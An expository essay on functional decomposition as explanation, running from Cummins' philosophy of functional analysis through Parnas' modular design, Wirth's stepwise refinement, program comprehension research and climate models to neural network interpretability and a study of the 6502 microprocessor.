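# Functional decomposition as an explanation of programs and of neural networks

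## What it means to explain a capacity by its parts

Functional decomposition explains what a complex system can do by dividing its overall task into smaller tasks, showing how those tasks fit together, and then finding what carries out each one. Programmers routinely explain large programs this way, and physiologists explain digestion in much the same way. In recent years, researchers have tried to do it for trained neural networks, including the language models behind current chatbots. Networks are harder to explain this way because they come as enormous lists of numbers that nobody wrote, without the separate, named tasks that programmers write into a program's text.

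Whether we can explain a network the way a programmer explains a program depends on what such an explanation must contain. The best-known answer comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*. His examples are mostly hearts, kidneys and assembly lines, but he also had computers in mind. He called this style of explanation functional analysis, after its method.

### Capacities, and two ways to explain them

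A capacity is something a system can do under suitable conditions, such as sorting a list or pumping blood. Cummins treats capacities as dispositions. To call sugar water-soluble, for example, is to say that it would dissolve if put in water. Most objects would not, so some special fact about sugar must account for its solubility. Explaining the disposition means identifying that fact.

One way to explain a regularity is to bring it under a general law, which Cummins calls the subsumption strategy. His example is the tendency of some objects to rise in water when released. An object of mass m and watertight volume V rises if m/V < ρ, where ρ is the density of water. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes up with a force equal to the weight of the water displaced, ρVg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The object's own weight is mg. When released, it therefore has a net upward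 force of (ρV − m)g on it, and anything under a net upward force accelerates upward. The explanation uses one feature of the object and some laws that hold for everything. It does not refer to the object's parts, and a cork and a sealed empty bottle rise for the same reason.

The analytical strategy instead breaks a capacity into several other capacities, belonging either to the system or to its components, such that exercising them in the right organisation amounts to exercising the original one. Cummins calls this organised exercise "programmed", meaning only that a program or flow chart could specify it. An assembly line, for example, can build a product because its stations can do their tasks and do them in a certain order. A worker at one station does many other things during the day, but only the part that figures in the explanation of the line's output is the worker's function there.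 If the line makes two products, a skill that matters for one may be irrelevant to the other. A circuit diagram gives the same kind of analysis, with each symbol standing for any physical object that has a certain electrical capacity and the connecting lines showing the organisation.

The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe if no step requires special skill. The whole cook does the stirring, yet stirring still has a function in the recipe, perhaps to keep the mixture from sticking to the pot. Stirring may have a different function elsewhere in the same recipe.

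The philosopher Gilbert Ryle objected that explaining an intelligent ability by further inner abilities never ends, since those need explaining too. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* gives the standard answer. Each round of analysis has to produce simpler functions than the round before, and the process stops at functions so simple that a physical law explains how something performs them. In a computer, these are the operations built into the hardware.

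Cummins later grew more doubtful about laws. His essay on psychological explanation, *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues that a law only describes what happens and does not explain why. For example, sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the tables. We can also explain something we cannot predict. We understand well enough why a falling leaf moves as it does, but we have no hope of computing its path. Similarly, a researcher might learn to predict a neural network's answers very accurately and still have no idea how the network produces them.

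### The schema

Cummins condenses the analytical strategy into a definition of what it is for a part to have a function. Lightly reworded, it runs:

> The function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, if and only if x can φ in s and A adequately explains how s can ψ partly by citing x's ability to φ in s.

Let x be the heart, s the circulatory system, φ pumping, and ψ the transport of food, oxygen and waste. The heart functions as a pump because it can pump, and because a good explanation of how the circulatory system transports these things relies on the heart's pumping. The capacity to be explained, ψ, can be called the global function, and pumping a subfunction.

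The definition assigns functions only "relative to an analysis". "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification only because everybody has the same background analysis in mind. The definition also requires that x can actually do what is attributed to it. A safety device that has never been capable of preventing an accident does not have that function, even if it is advertised as having it. Finally, the definition gives no function to a system that is not part of a larger one. A bee has functions in a hive, but an organism considered on its own has only capacities, which one can analyse.

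### How much an analysis explains

The schema is easy to satisfy. Cummins gives the example of the noise of the circulatory system. Every part makes its own sound all the time, and the sounds combine into a characteristic hum. The heartbeat makes the hum throb, and since the heart can beat at different rates, the system can throb at different tempos. This account is presumably true, and it has the outward form of a functional analysis because it explains a capacity of the whole by capacities of the parts, but almost nobody would learn anything from it.

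Cummins proposes that an analysis is more interesting the simpler its subfunctions are than the global function, the more they differ in kind from it, and the more sophisticated the organisation that joins them. The sophistication of the organisation depends on the other two factors, because a wide gap between the subfunctions and the global function needs an elaborate organisation to bridge it. The analysis in the noise example is of little interest by this measure, because it explains a sound by other sounds and the organisation consists only of the parts sounding together.

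Multiplication is a better example. To work out 27 times 32 on paper, a person multiplies single digits (2 times 7, 2 times 2 and so on), carries, shifts one row to the left, and adds 54 and 810 to get 864. The digit products are far simpler than the whole, and a child can memorise them all, but they are still multiplications, so they are not very different in kind. An analysis that went down to circuits that compare two binary digits would have subfunctions that hardly resemble multiplication, and it would need a much longer account of how they are organised. Cummins admires this kind of gap in automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, which shows how a device that can only store ones and zeros might come to solve logic problems.

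The more a capacity is explained by how its parts are organised, the less the physical details matter. A person and a machine may solve a problem in substantially the same way, whereas a bell and a synthesiser make similar sounds in different ways. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, makes the related point that one analysis of a refrigerator factory could fit steam-driven or electrical machines, and human or robot workers.

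Cummins admits that the three measures give no sharp line between real functional analyses and pointless ones, which he calls perhaps "philosophically disappointing". This matters less here than it did for him, because one proposed explanation of a network can still be better than another by these measures.

### Whether too many things have functions

Critics object to this looseness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* collects the standard cases. A bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow, so it seems to have a function. The heart's thumping contributes to the body's capacity to make sounds that a doctor can hear, yet biologists do not list thumping among the heart's functions. On this account, a part may even have a function because it contributes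 to a disease.

Cummins replies that the heart may well be a noise-maker relative to some capacity, and he denies that any further fact settles which of its effects is the genuine function. As for the dirt in the pipe, he appeals to the three measures. Blocking liquid is neither much simpler than what the pipe does nor different in kind, so talk of functions gains nothing. The encyclopedia notes that critics find this restriction vague. They are right to some extent, and Paul Davies has tried to tighten it by granting functions only to effects that arise from a system's hierarchical organisation. But the objection is strongest against someone who wants the word "function" to mark a part's proper purpose. A plumber who wants to know why water flows only one way through the pipe still needs an explanation that mentions the dirt.

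Philosophers who want functions to be proper purposes usually define a part's function by why the part is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports Larry Wright's 1973 formula, on which the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied the idea to evolution, defining a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. On these "selected-effects" accounts, making sounds is not a function of the heart. The accounts also make sense of malfunction, because a part can have a function it is currently unable to perform, which Millikan considers important (*In Defense of Proper Functions*). Under Cummins' definition, a heart too deformed to pump lacks the function of pumping, and he accepts that result.

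Cummins argued against any such appeal to history on the grounds that mutation produces a structure regardless of what the structure will do, so what it does cannot explain why an organism has it. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replies that this is true of how a structure first arises but not of how it spreads. If hearts of a certain type helped earlier animals survive, their pumping is part of the reason animals today have hearts of that type. The reply seems correct, but it leaves the analytical strategy untouched, and McClamrock agrees with Cummins that the main purpose of functional analysis is to explain present capacities. Why a part is present and what it contributes are separate questions, and many philosophers of biology now use a different notion of function for each.

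### Leaving the designer out

For artifacts, a third candidate for a part's function is what the designer meant it to do. Cummins sets this aside too. He imagines an apparent sundial that formed by accident when an ancient building collapsed and a fragment of stone fell upright into a mosaic. Local people have told the time by its shadow ever since. One can still explain how it tells time, even though nobody put the fragment there to cast a shadow.

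His reasons are practical. The systems for which science most needs functional analyses, such as brains and societies, mostly have no designer to consult. Archaeologists dig up devices whose makers left no account of them. Even when there is a designer, a system may not work as intended, and complex computers are one of his examples. A comment above a block of code records what the programmer meant it to do, but if the code does something else, an explanation of the program's behaviour has to follow the code.

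Cummins' account can be used for trained networks, which have designers of a sort but none who decided what each part should do. It concerns the network as it stands, which researchers can examine directly. A selected-effects account might also fit these networks, since training keeps the changes that improve their answers. But applying it would require knowing the training history, and a part that arose for one reason might now do something else.

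### Analysis and implementation

An analysis can describe a correct way to do a task without describing how a particular system does it. In his later essay, Cummins describes two machines that multiply. One uses the digit-by-digit method taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. They give the same answers but differ in timing. The machine that adds repeatedly takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the other machine's time depends mainly on the number of digits. Such side effects help to show which analysis is true of which machine, but they are not conclusive, since an engineer could build a school-method machine that delays its answers to imitate the slower one.

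So a full explanation includes an analysis of what the subfunctions are and how they are organised, and an account of what in the system carries out each one. Cummins writes that without this account of the implementation, there is no reason to think that the analysis describes how the capacity works in this system. Some philosophers go further and regard every functional analysis as an incomplete description of a mechanism.

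Dividing a task into subtasks and dividing a system into components are different activities, and the divisions may not match. In artifacts, each subfunction often has its own component, partly because this makes repairs easier. But a person who multiplies 27 by 32 has the capacity to multiply 2 by 7, and as far as anyone knows, no piece of the brain has that capacity. Conversely, taking a computer apart yields components whose individual capacities appear nowhere in a sensible account of what the whole computer does.

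### Near-decomposability

Whether they match depends a good deal on how the thing is built. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon described the favourable case in *The architecture of complexity* (1962). His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature differs from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, each room has settled to a single temperature, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at the same temperature.

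Heat flows between cubicles i and j at a rate rᵢⱼ per degree of temperature difference. In a square table of these rates, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large entries form blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each block behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, but over a long period it responds to them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-term behavior.

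A well-organised program has a similar structure, with many interactions within each module and only a few values passing between modules, so a reader can study one module at a time. Simon thought this structure was common in nature. He also saw that the evidence might be biased, since we may largely fail to understand complex systems without it, and so leave them out of our examples. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a later reprint of the paper, found Simon's hope "a little optimistic" because the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects can be hard to predict even when the connections are few or weak.

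### Neural networks and how researchers intervene on them

A neural network consists of units, each of which does a small calculation. A unit takes in numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and applies a simple fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

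The weights begin as random numbers. During training, a procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. People choose the layout, the examples and the procedure, but the procedure sets the weights. Cummins noticed that people can therefore train a network to do a task they have no idea how to do, and afterwards still have little idea how the network does it, whereas nobody can write an ordinary program to bid in bridge without knowing how to work out a bid.

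The formula above gives every unit's behaviour exactly, so in one sense the bottom level of the explanation is already complete. But in any network, each unit adds a little to the answer and together the units produce it, so saying this explains about as much as the analysis of circulatory noise. The explanation still needs a middle level, made up of subfunctions simpler than the task and an organisation that joins them.

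Current language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into short pieces called tokens and holds a long list of numbers for each position in the text. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from some positions to others, and small feed-forward networks, built from units like the one above, work on each position separately. Every component adds its result to the same shared lists, so a late layer can use anything an earlier one added. Nothing in this design keeps the interactions between groups of components weak, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether training leaves a transformer nearly decomposable.

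The simplest experiment is ablation, in which the researcher disables a component, for instance by fixing its output at zero or at its average value, and checks which capacities get worse. A part can have a function without being necessary, however. Cummins used the example of the left kidney, which can be removed without stopping the body from clearing waste from the blood, because the right kidney still does so. Similarly, if a network has duplicated parts, disabling one would leave the capacity intact, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the part plays no role in it. When a capacity does disappear, ablation shows that the component mattered but not what it did.

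An interchange intervention tests a more specific guess. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that a certain group of units holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 9 and records the activations of those units. The researcher then runs it on 4, 4 and 5, which sum to 13, but replaces the units' activations with the recorded ones. If the guess is right, the network should add 5 to the sum of 1 and 2 and answer 8. An answer of 13 or a meaningless number would count against the guess. A single success proves little, because other arrangements might also give 8 on that pair of inputs, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs. They have since built a formal test of implementation on the same idea.

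## A program explained by its author: the keyword index

Functional analysis is easiest when a program's author has published the design. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the software engineer David Parnas described two ways of dividing the same small program into parts. He wanted to teach other programmers how to split up large projects, but his comparison is also a good test of whether a program has only one correct decomposition.

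The program produces a KWIC ("key word in context") index, which lets a reader look up a title by any word in it. It takes lines of text and forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. Then it prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. Parnas thought a good programmer could write it in a week or two, but asked his readers to treat it as if it were a large project.

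Take two titles, *Sense and Sensibility* and *Northanger Abbey*. A line of n words has n circular shifts, so here there are 3 + 2 = 5:

| Shift | Text | Line | Starts at | Place in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sense and Sensibility | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | and Sensibility Sense | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | Sensibility Sense and | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | Northanger Abbey | 2 | 23 | 3 |
| 5 | Abbey Northanger | 2 | 34 | 1 |

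The printed index is sorted without regard to capitals, so it begins with "Abbey Northanger" and ends with "Sensibility Sense and". The numbers in the "Starts at" column are character positions counted through both titles, including one extra character after each word to mark its end.

### Dividing the program by steps or by decisions

The obvious design divides the program into the steps it performs, in order, and Parnas expected most programmers to choose it. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, four characters to a cell. A circular shift module then builds a table of number pairs, one for each shift, giving the line it comes from and the position where it starts. For the two titles, the table is (1, 1), (1, 7), (1, 11), (2, 23), (2, 34). An alphabetising module sorts the pairs by the alphabetical order of their shifts: (2, 34), (1, 7), (2, 23), (1, 1), (1, 11). An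 output module prints the shifts in that order, and a master control module runs the other four in turn.

This works without copying any shift out in full, but several modules have to locate characters in memory themselves. To read the A of "Abbey", the alphabetising module must find character 34, the second of the four characters in the ninth cell. If someone later stores one character per cell to save time, the A will be in cell 34 and the ninth cell will hold the d of "and". Parnas concluded that a change like this would mean rewriting part of every module.

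His other design begins with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and each module hides one of them from the rest. He called this information hiding. A line storage module holds the text, which other modules can reach only through that module's functions. One of these, CHAR(r, w, c), returns the cth character of the wth word in line r, so CHAR(2, 2, 1) is A however the module stores the text. A circular shifter provides a similar function, CSCHAR, which treats each shift as a line, so CSCHAR(5, 1, 1) is also A. The shifter can keep a full copy of every shift, keep a table, or work out each character on request, and the rest of the program runs the same way. The alphabetiser provides ITH(i), which returns the number of the shift that comes ith in alphabetical order, so ITH(1) is 5. The design still has modules for input, output and master control, but they contain nothing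 about memory cells.

Parnas listed five decisions that might well change and worked out which modules each change would affect:

| Decision that changes | Division by steps | Division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a cell | Every module | Line storage |
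| Keeping a table of shifts instead of full copies | Circular shift, alphabetising, output | Circular shifter |
| Alphabetising everything before printing starts | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetiser |

Parnas also thought the division by hidden decisions was easier to understand, though he called this a subjective judgment and did not test it on readers. In the division by steps, a reader of the output module needs to know something about the earlier modules, because the layout of their tables makes sense only in light of how they work. The list of changes is better evidence, since anyone can check it. If a programmer can rewrite one module without touching the others, a reader can probably understand it without reading the others. In Simon's terms, the division by hidden decisions is closer to being nearly decomposable.

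Parnas later found a mistake in his design. He had specified the order in which the circular shifter lists the shifts, which needlessly ruled out a version that produces them in alphabetical order from the start and leaves the alphabetiser with nothing to do.

### The same machine code

Parnas pointed out that the two designs need not lead to different programs. A system built one way "could conceivably be identical after assembly" to a system built the other way. Assembly is the translation of the programmer's text into instructions for the machine.

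He wanted this because calling a function takes time, and a program that calls one for every character will be slow. He proposed a tool that would replace a call with a copy of the function's instructions, as compilers now routinely do. The code that prints "Abbey" can then read the second character of the ninth cell directly, as in the division by steps, and line storage no longer exists as a separate stretch of code.

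So a program's behaviour and machine code may not determine which decomposition is right, though they rule out many. Someone who sees only the printed index cannot tell whether the program sorted the shifts beforehand or searched for each one when it was time to print it. The machine code shows which it did, and an analysis that gets this wrong is false of this program. But the operations in the code can still be grouped into parts in different ways. On one grouping, finding character 34 is the job of line storage, and on the other it is a small part of alphabetising. Under Cummins' definition both can be correct, since a part has a function only relative to an analysis. But a researcher who has only the running system should not expect to find the author's modules in it, even if the author had definite ones in mind.

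The same decomposition can also fit programs whose running code is very different. In an earlier project, Parnas designed a translator for a programming notation. He found that one division by hidden decisions suited both a compiler, which translates a whole program before it runs, and several kinds of interpreter, which carry out a program as they read it. The running code of these translators would have differed greatly.

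### Refining a task step by step

The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth described the classic method for decomposing a programming task in *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement* (1971). The programmer writes down the whole task as a single instruction, breaks it into a few more detailed instructions, and keeps breaking those up until the programming language provides every instruction that remains. This is a functional analysis of a system that does not exist yet.

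Wirth's example is the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. There are about 4.4 billion ways to put eight queens on the board (64!/(56! × 8!)). Wirth estimated that a computer checking ten thousand of them a second would take about 7 hours to find a solution. He instead filled the columns from left to right, going back to an earlier column whenever the current one had no safe square. This method finds a solution after 876 tests, in 0.09 seconds.

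His top-level program repeats a single step. It tries a column, and if there is a safe square, it places a queen there and moves on to the next column. Otherwise it goes back. The next refinement divides trying a column into moving down one square at a time and testing each square. To write the test, Wirth had to decide how to represent the board, and he had put this decision off on purpose, because it is hard to choose a good representation before knowing what the program will do with it. He settled on three lists, a, b and c, which record whether each row and each diagonal is still free. Along the diagonals that slope one way, the row number i and the column number j always have the same sum, and along those that slope the other way they have the same difference. The test is therefore:

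safe = a[i] and b[i + j] and c[i − j]

Programming languages provide addition, subtraction, lists and "and", so the refinement stops here.

This is a good analysis by Cummins' three measures. Looking up three entries in lists is far simpler than solving the puzzle, and nothing about it resembles chess. Most of the explanation lies in how the steps are organised, with one loop inside another and a rule for going back. The analysis of the keyword index does just as well if one keeps breaking it down. "Alphabetise the shifts" is still a large part of the original task, but it divides into comparing pairs of shifts and swapping those in the wrong order. Comparing two shifts divides into comparing their characters one by one, and to compare two characters, the hardware only has to compare two numbers.

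However, the measures do not help us choose between Parnas' two designs, because both end in the same operations. Refinement does not lead to a unique result either. Edsger Dijkstra suggested to Wirth a version of the queens program in which the procedure for one column calls itself for the next. When Wirth extended both versions to find every solution, each tested squares 15,720 times and found the same 92 solutions in the same order, and he regarded them as the same algorithm. Dijkstra describes a similar experience in *A first example of stepwise program composition*. While writing the text, he thought of a new way to refine an example he had often used in examinations, and it left the algorithm essentially unchanged.

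### Reading someone else's program

Programmers spend much of their time working in the opposite direction, from existing code to an idea of its parts. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports that understanding code takes up about 52% to 70% of the time developers spend maintaining and extending software. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) gives the same range and cites studies from 1991 to 2017, so the figure describes programmers who worked without today's AI assistants.

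Tiemens (1989), in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, summarises two influential accounts of how readers understand programs. Ruven Brooks held that readers mostly work top-down. They begin with a guess about the whole program, perhaps from its name alone, and derive more specific guesses until they reach some they can check against the code. They then look for what Brooks called beacons, which are familiar signs of a certain operation. For example, a pair of loops with a comparison and a swap inside suggests sorting. As guesses succeed, readers mark off the lines that each one explains, and they understand the program completely when they have matched every guess to code and explained every line. Elliot Soloway put more weight on working bottom-up, where readers recognise short stock patterns in the code and combine them into larger and larger goals.

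Susan Wiedenbeck tested the idea of beacons by having programmers study a program briefly and then recall it. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the other lines. Novices recalled 13% of the beacon lines and 30% of the others. Tiemens attributes the novices' reversed result partly to the layout, since the other lines included bare "begin" and "end" markers, and novices tended to remember the start of the program while many beacons lay deep inside it. The experiment supports beacons only for experts, and only indirectly, because it assumes that people remember the lines they used to understand the program.

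More recent work treats the two directions as complementary. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), developers switch between them depending on the task and context. The 2025 literature review adds that novices tend to work bottom-up because they lack the background to guess well. In a controlled experiment, *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025), labels naming the algorithms in the code improved programmers' comprehension, and several participants said the labels helped them work top-down. *Faster but Not Wiser* found that programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, on existing code could work faster without understanding the code better.

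Readers of a program get a lot of help from conventions they share with its author. A variable named UserSelection, for example, probably has something to do with input. But familiar expectations can also mislead. According to Brooks, a reader who sees a program print numbers in ascending order will keep believing that it sorts them, even after failing to find the sorting code. Such a reader would have trouble with the version of the keyword index that produces the shifts in alphabetical order from the start, because that version never sorts them.

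### Naur's argument that the text is not enough

Some programmers doubt that any amount of reading can recover everything that matters. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) based this view on experience with large programs. In one example, a group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the original programmers. Yet in several major cases, they proposed patches that would have spoiled the compiler's structure, although that structure already offered a simple solution, which the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem immediately. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without the original group's advice, the old structure was still visible,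 but the many additions had made it useless.

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, concluded that the main product of programming is a "theory" held by the programmers. He took the word from Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do something and to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece deals with and why it is as it is. Above all, the programmer can see how best to fit in a change. Naur thought no document could hold this knowledge, because fitting in a change depends on seeing what the new demand resembles, and nobody can write down complete criteria for resemblance. In his view, a program is dead once its team breaks up, even if it still runs, and recovering its theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

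The compiler story is good evidence that capable people can read a full account of a design and still fail to absorb it. Naur's "strictly impossible" goes well beyond that evidence, and he softens it by adding that a revival is costly and may lead to a theory different from the original. Much of what the second group lacked also concerned what to do next with the compiler. Someone who only wants to know how the existing compiler translates a program may need much less, and may find it all in the text.

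AI coding agents have revived the argument. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues, contrary to Naur, that because agents remember nothing between sessions, a program's theory must live outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) instead holds that well-written natural language can convey the theory very effectively. Agents' need for the theory to be in the text does not show that it is there. But agents do modify large programs with only the text to start from, which counts against Naur's strongest claim. A harder test is whether their changes fit the program's design, a test the second compiler group failed.

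### When the modules depend on each other

Software can also lose the divisions that its authors gave it. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that this has happened to global climate models. These large programs are nominally modular, with submodels for the atmosphere, the oceans, ice, clouds and so on. But Lenhard and Winsberg consider it extremely difficult or even impossible to gain "analytic understanding" of them, that is, to identify how far each submodel contributes to the successes and failures of the whole.

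When Parnas divides the keyword index by steps, each module finishes its work and leaves a completed table for the next. Part of the trouble with a climate model is that its submodels run together, and each keeps changing the conditions for the others. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, quotes Lenhard and Winsberg, who describe the result as an interaction of the modules, "not the interaction of the results of the modules", and call this fuzzy modularity.

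The way scientists build the models makes it worse. Many processes in clouds are too small for the model to calculate directly, so modellers replace them with simplified formulas that contain adjustable numbers. Lenhard (2016) notes in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* that the formulas for clouds typically contain more than two dozen of these numbers, most of them without a clear physical meaning. Modellers tune them by watching how the whole model behaves, so errors in different parts can cancel out. For example, if the clouds in a model reflect too much sunlight and the sea ice too little, the total may be about right, and correcting only the ice will then make the model worse.

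Kludges have a similar effect. A kludge is a quick repair that gets the whole program working without a principled reason. Lenhard describes chemical engineers who had to use a software package whose code they knew to be poor but could not see, so they altered their own code to make up for its faults. Later code comes to depend on such repairs, which makes them risky to remove.

Lenhard argues that the same is true of simulations outside climate science. Adjustable numbers let simulations make predictions where theory alone cannot, and he finds this pattern in thermodynamics and quantum chemistry too. Neural networks are an extreme case, since training adjusts every weight according to the error of the whole network.

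O'Loughlin thinks Lenhard and Winsberg are too pessimistic. In one recent case, scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model produced surface temperatures that were too high when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to the components that produce clouds. O'Loughlin also objects that the standard of identifying "the extent to which" each submodel contributes is so obscure that its defenders could dismiss any diagnosis.

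Both objections are fair. The temperature case shows that scientists can sometimes use experiments to find the part responsible for a particular change, even in a program this tangled. It does not divide credit for the model's results among the submodels, but there may be no such division. If a program multiplies a 3 from one part by a 4 from another, there is no correct way to divide the 12 between them.

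### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

People who say they understand a program may mean different things. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used.

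Someone has functional transparency if they know that the keyword index program forms the shifts, sorts them by a certain method and prints them. For structural transparency, they must also know, for example, that the pair (2, 34) stands for "Abbey Northanger" and which code produced it. Neither kind of transparency will explain a wrong letter in one printed copy caused by a faulty memory cell. Parnas' two designs can have the same algorithm and even the same runs, and differ only in how easily a reader can gain structural transparency from the source text.

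Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Cosmologists knew what calculation two standard software packages were supposed to perform, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of telescopes carried by balloons, and reading the code would not reveal this. Kludges reduce functional transparency because a climate model may seem to follow a tidy algorithm while its repairs change what it computes.

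Creel also warns against treating a trace of every step as an explanation. Given enough time, anyone can follow a program line by line and still not see how the steps together produce the result. In a smaller neural network, one can trace how every unit responds to a new image and predict how the network will classify it. Creel concludes that this is still not functional transparency, because it does not show how the algorithm the network learned produces the classification.

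## A microprocessor studied without its design

Engineers know the complete design of many computer chips, so a chip is a good test for methods of finding out how a system works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used an old chip to test the methods neuroscientists use to study brains. They recorded the chip's activity and disabled its parts, as an experimenter would with an animal, and compared what they learned with the design. The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio.

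### The chip and its design

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. An earlier team had removed the casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out from the pictures how its 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor is a switch with three terminals. The voltage at one controls whether current flows between the other two. From these connections, a computer can simulate the chip and calculate the voltage on every wire at every moment, which is more complete data than anyone has about a brain.

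Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as the chip's three "behaviours". The simulation was too slow to play and had no controls, so the chip only started each game up and drew what appears without a player.

The design they hoped to recover is one that most computer science students learn. The processor repeats a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. To add two numbers, for example, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit and the registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each. The result goes into a register or back to memory, and a clock signal synchronizes the steps. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is built from one-bit adders. These are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. This is a functional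 analysis in Cummins' sense, and a very good one, because the transistors act only as switches, which is very different from running a video game. Engineers also know which part of the chip carries out each subfunction.

### Disabling one transistor at a time

The first experiment on the running chip was a series of ablations. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. Of the transistors, 1,560 stopped all three games when disabled, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

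The chip's transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which any game may use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to label some of them Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors. A neuroscientist who got similar results from an animal might conclude that 186 of its parts each specialise in a single behaviour.

A one-bit adder shows how a general-purpose part can look specialised. It adds two binary digits, plus any carry from the column to the right, and produces a digit and a carry of its own. If a fault fixes its outgoing carry at 0, then 1 + 0 still gives 1, but 1 + 1 gives 0 instead of binary 10. A game that never needs a carry from that column while it starts up will draw its first frame as usual, but a game that does need one may crash. An experimenter who tested only these two games would find that one needs the component and the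 other does not, even though the component's job in every program is to pass a carry to the next column.

Running Donkey Kong is not the function of any transistor under Cummins' definition. An analysis of how the chip runs the game would cite a transistor's ability to switch, which helps an adder add, which in turn helps the chip carry out certain instructions. It would not cite a transistor's ability to run Donkey Kong, because no transistor has that ability. Whether a fault stops only one game depends on which programs the experimenter tried. Jonas and Kording expected the pattern not to carry over to other games.

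The 1,565 harmless transistors may not be idle, either. Some may matter only after the first frame, or only in other programs. A transistor that is stuck on is also different from one that is missing, so the damage it causes may reveal little about what it normally contributes.

### Recording the chip's activity

Neuroscientists also record brain activity, usually by counting the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons produce. Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike.

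Jonas and Kording began with tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some feature of the outside world. For each transistor, they plotted the rate of switching against the brightness of the pixel that the game had most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clear peak. They displayed five of these, knowing from the design that none was directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspected that the tuning arose because the game passes through stages that differ both in the picture's brightness and in what the processor is doing.

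Next they looked for correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs showed almost none, but large groups switched together in a very different pattern from the one expected if the transistors were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. In the chip, the interactions are simple and fully understood, yet these statistics give no sign of a register or an adder.

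A method called Granger causality came closer to the chip's organisation. It tests whether the past of one signal, X, helps to predict another signal, Y, better than Y's own past does. In its simplest form, the researcher fits two formulas to the data:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₖYₜ₋ₖ + error

Yₜ = c₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + cₖYₜ₋ₖ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + bₖXₜ₋ₖ + error

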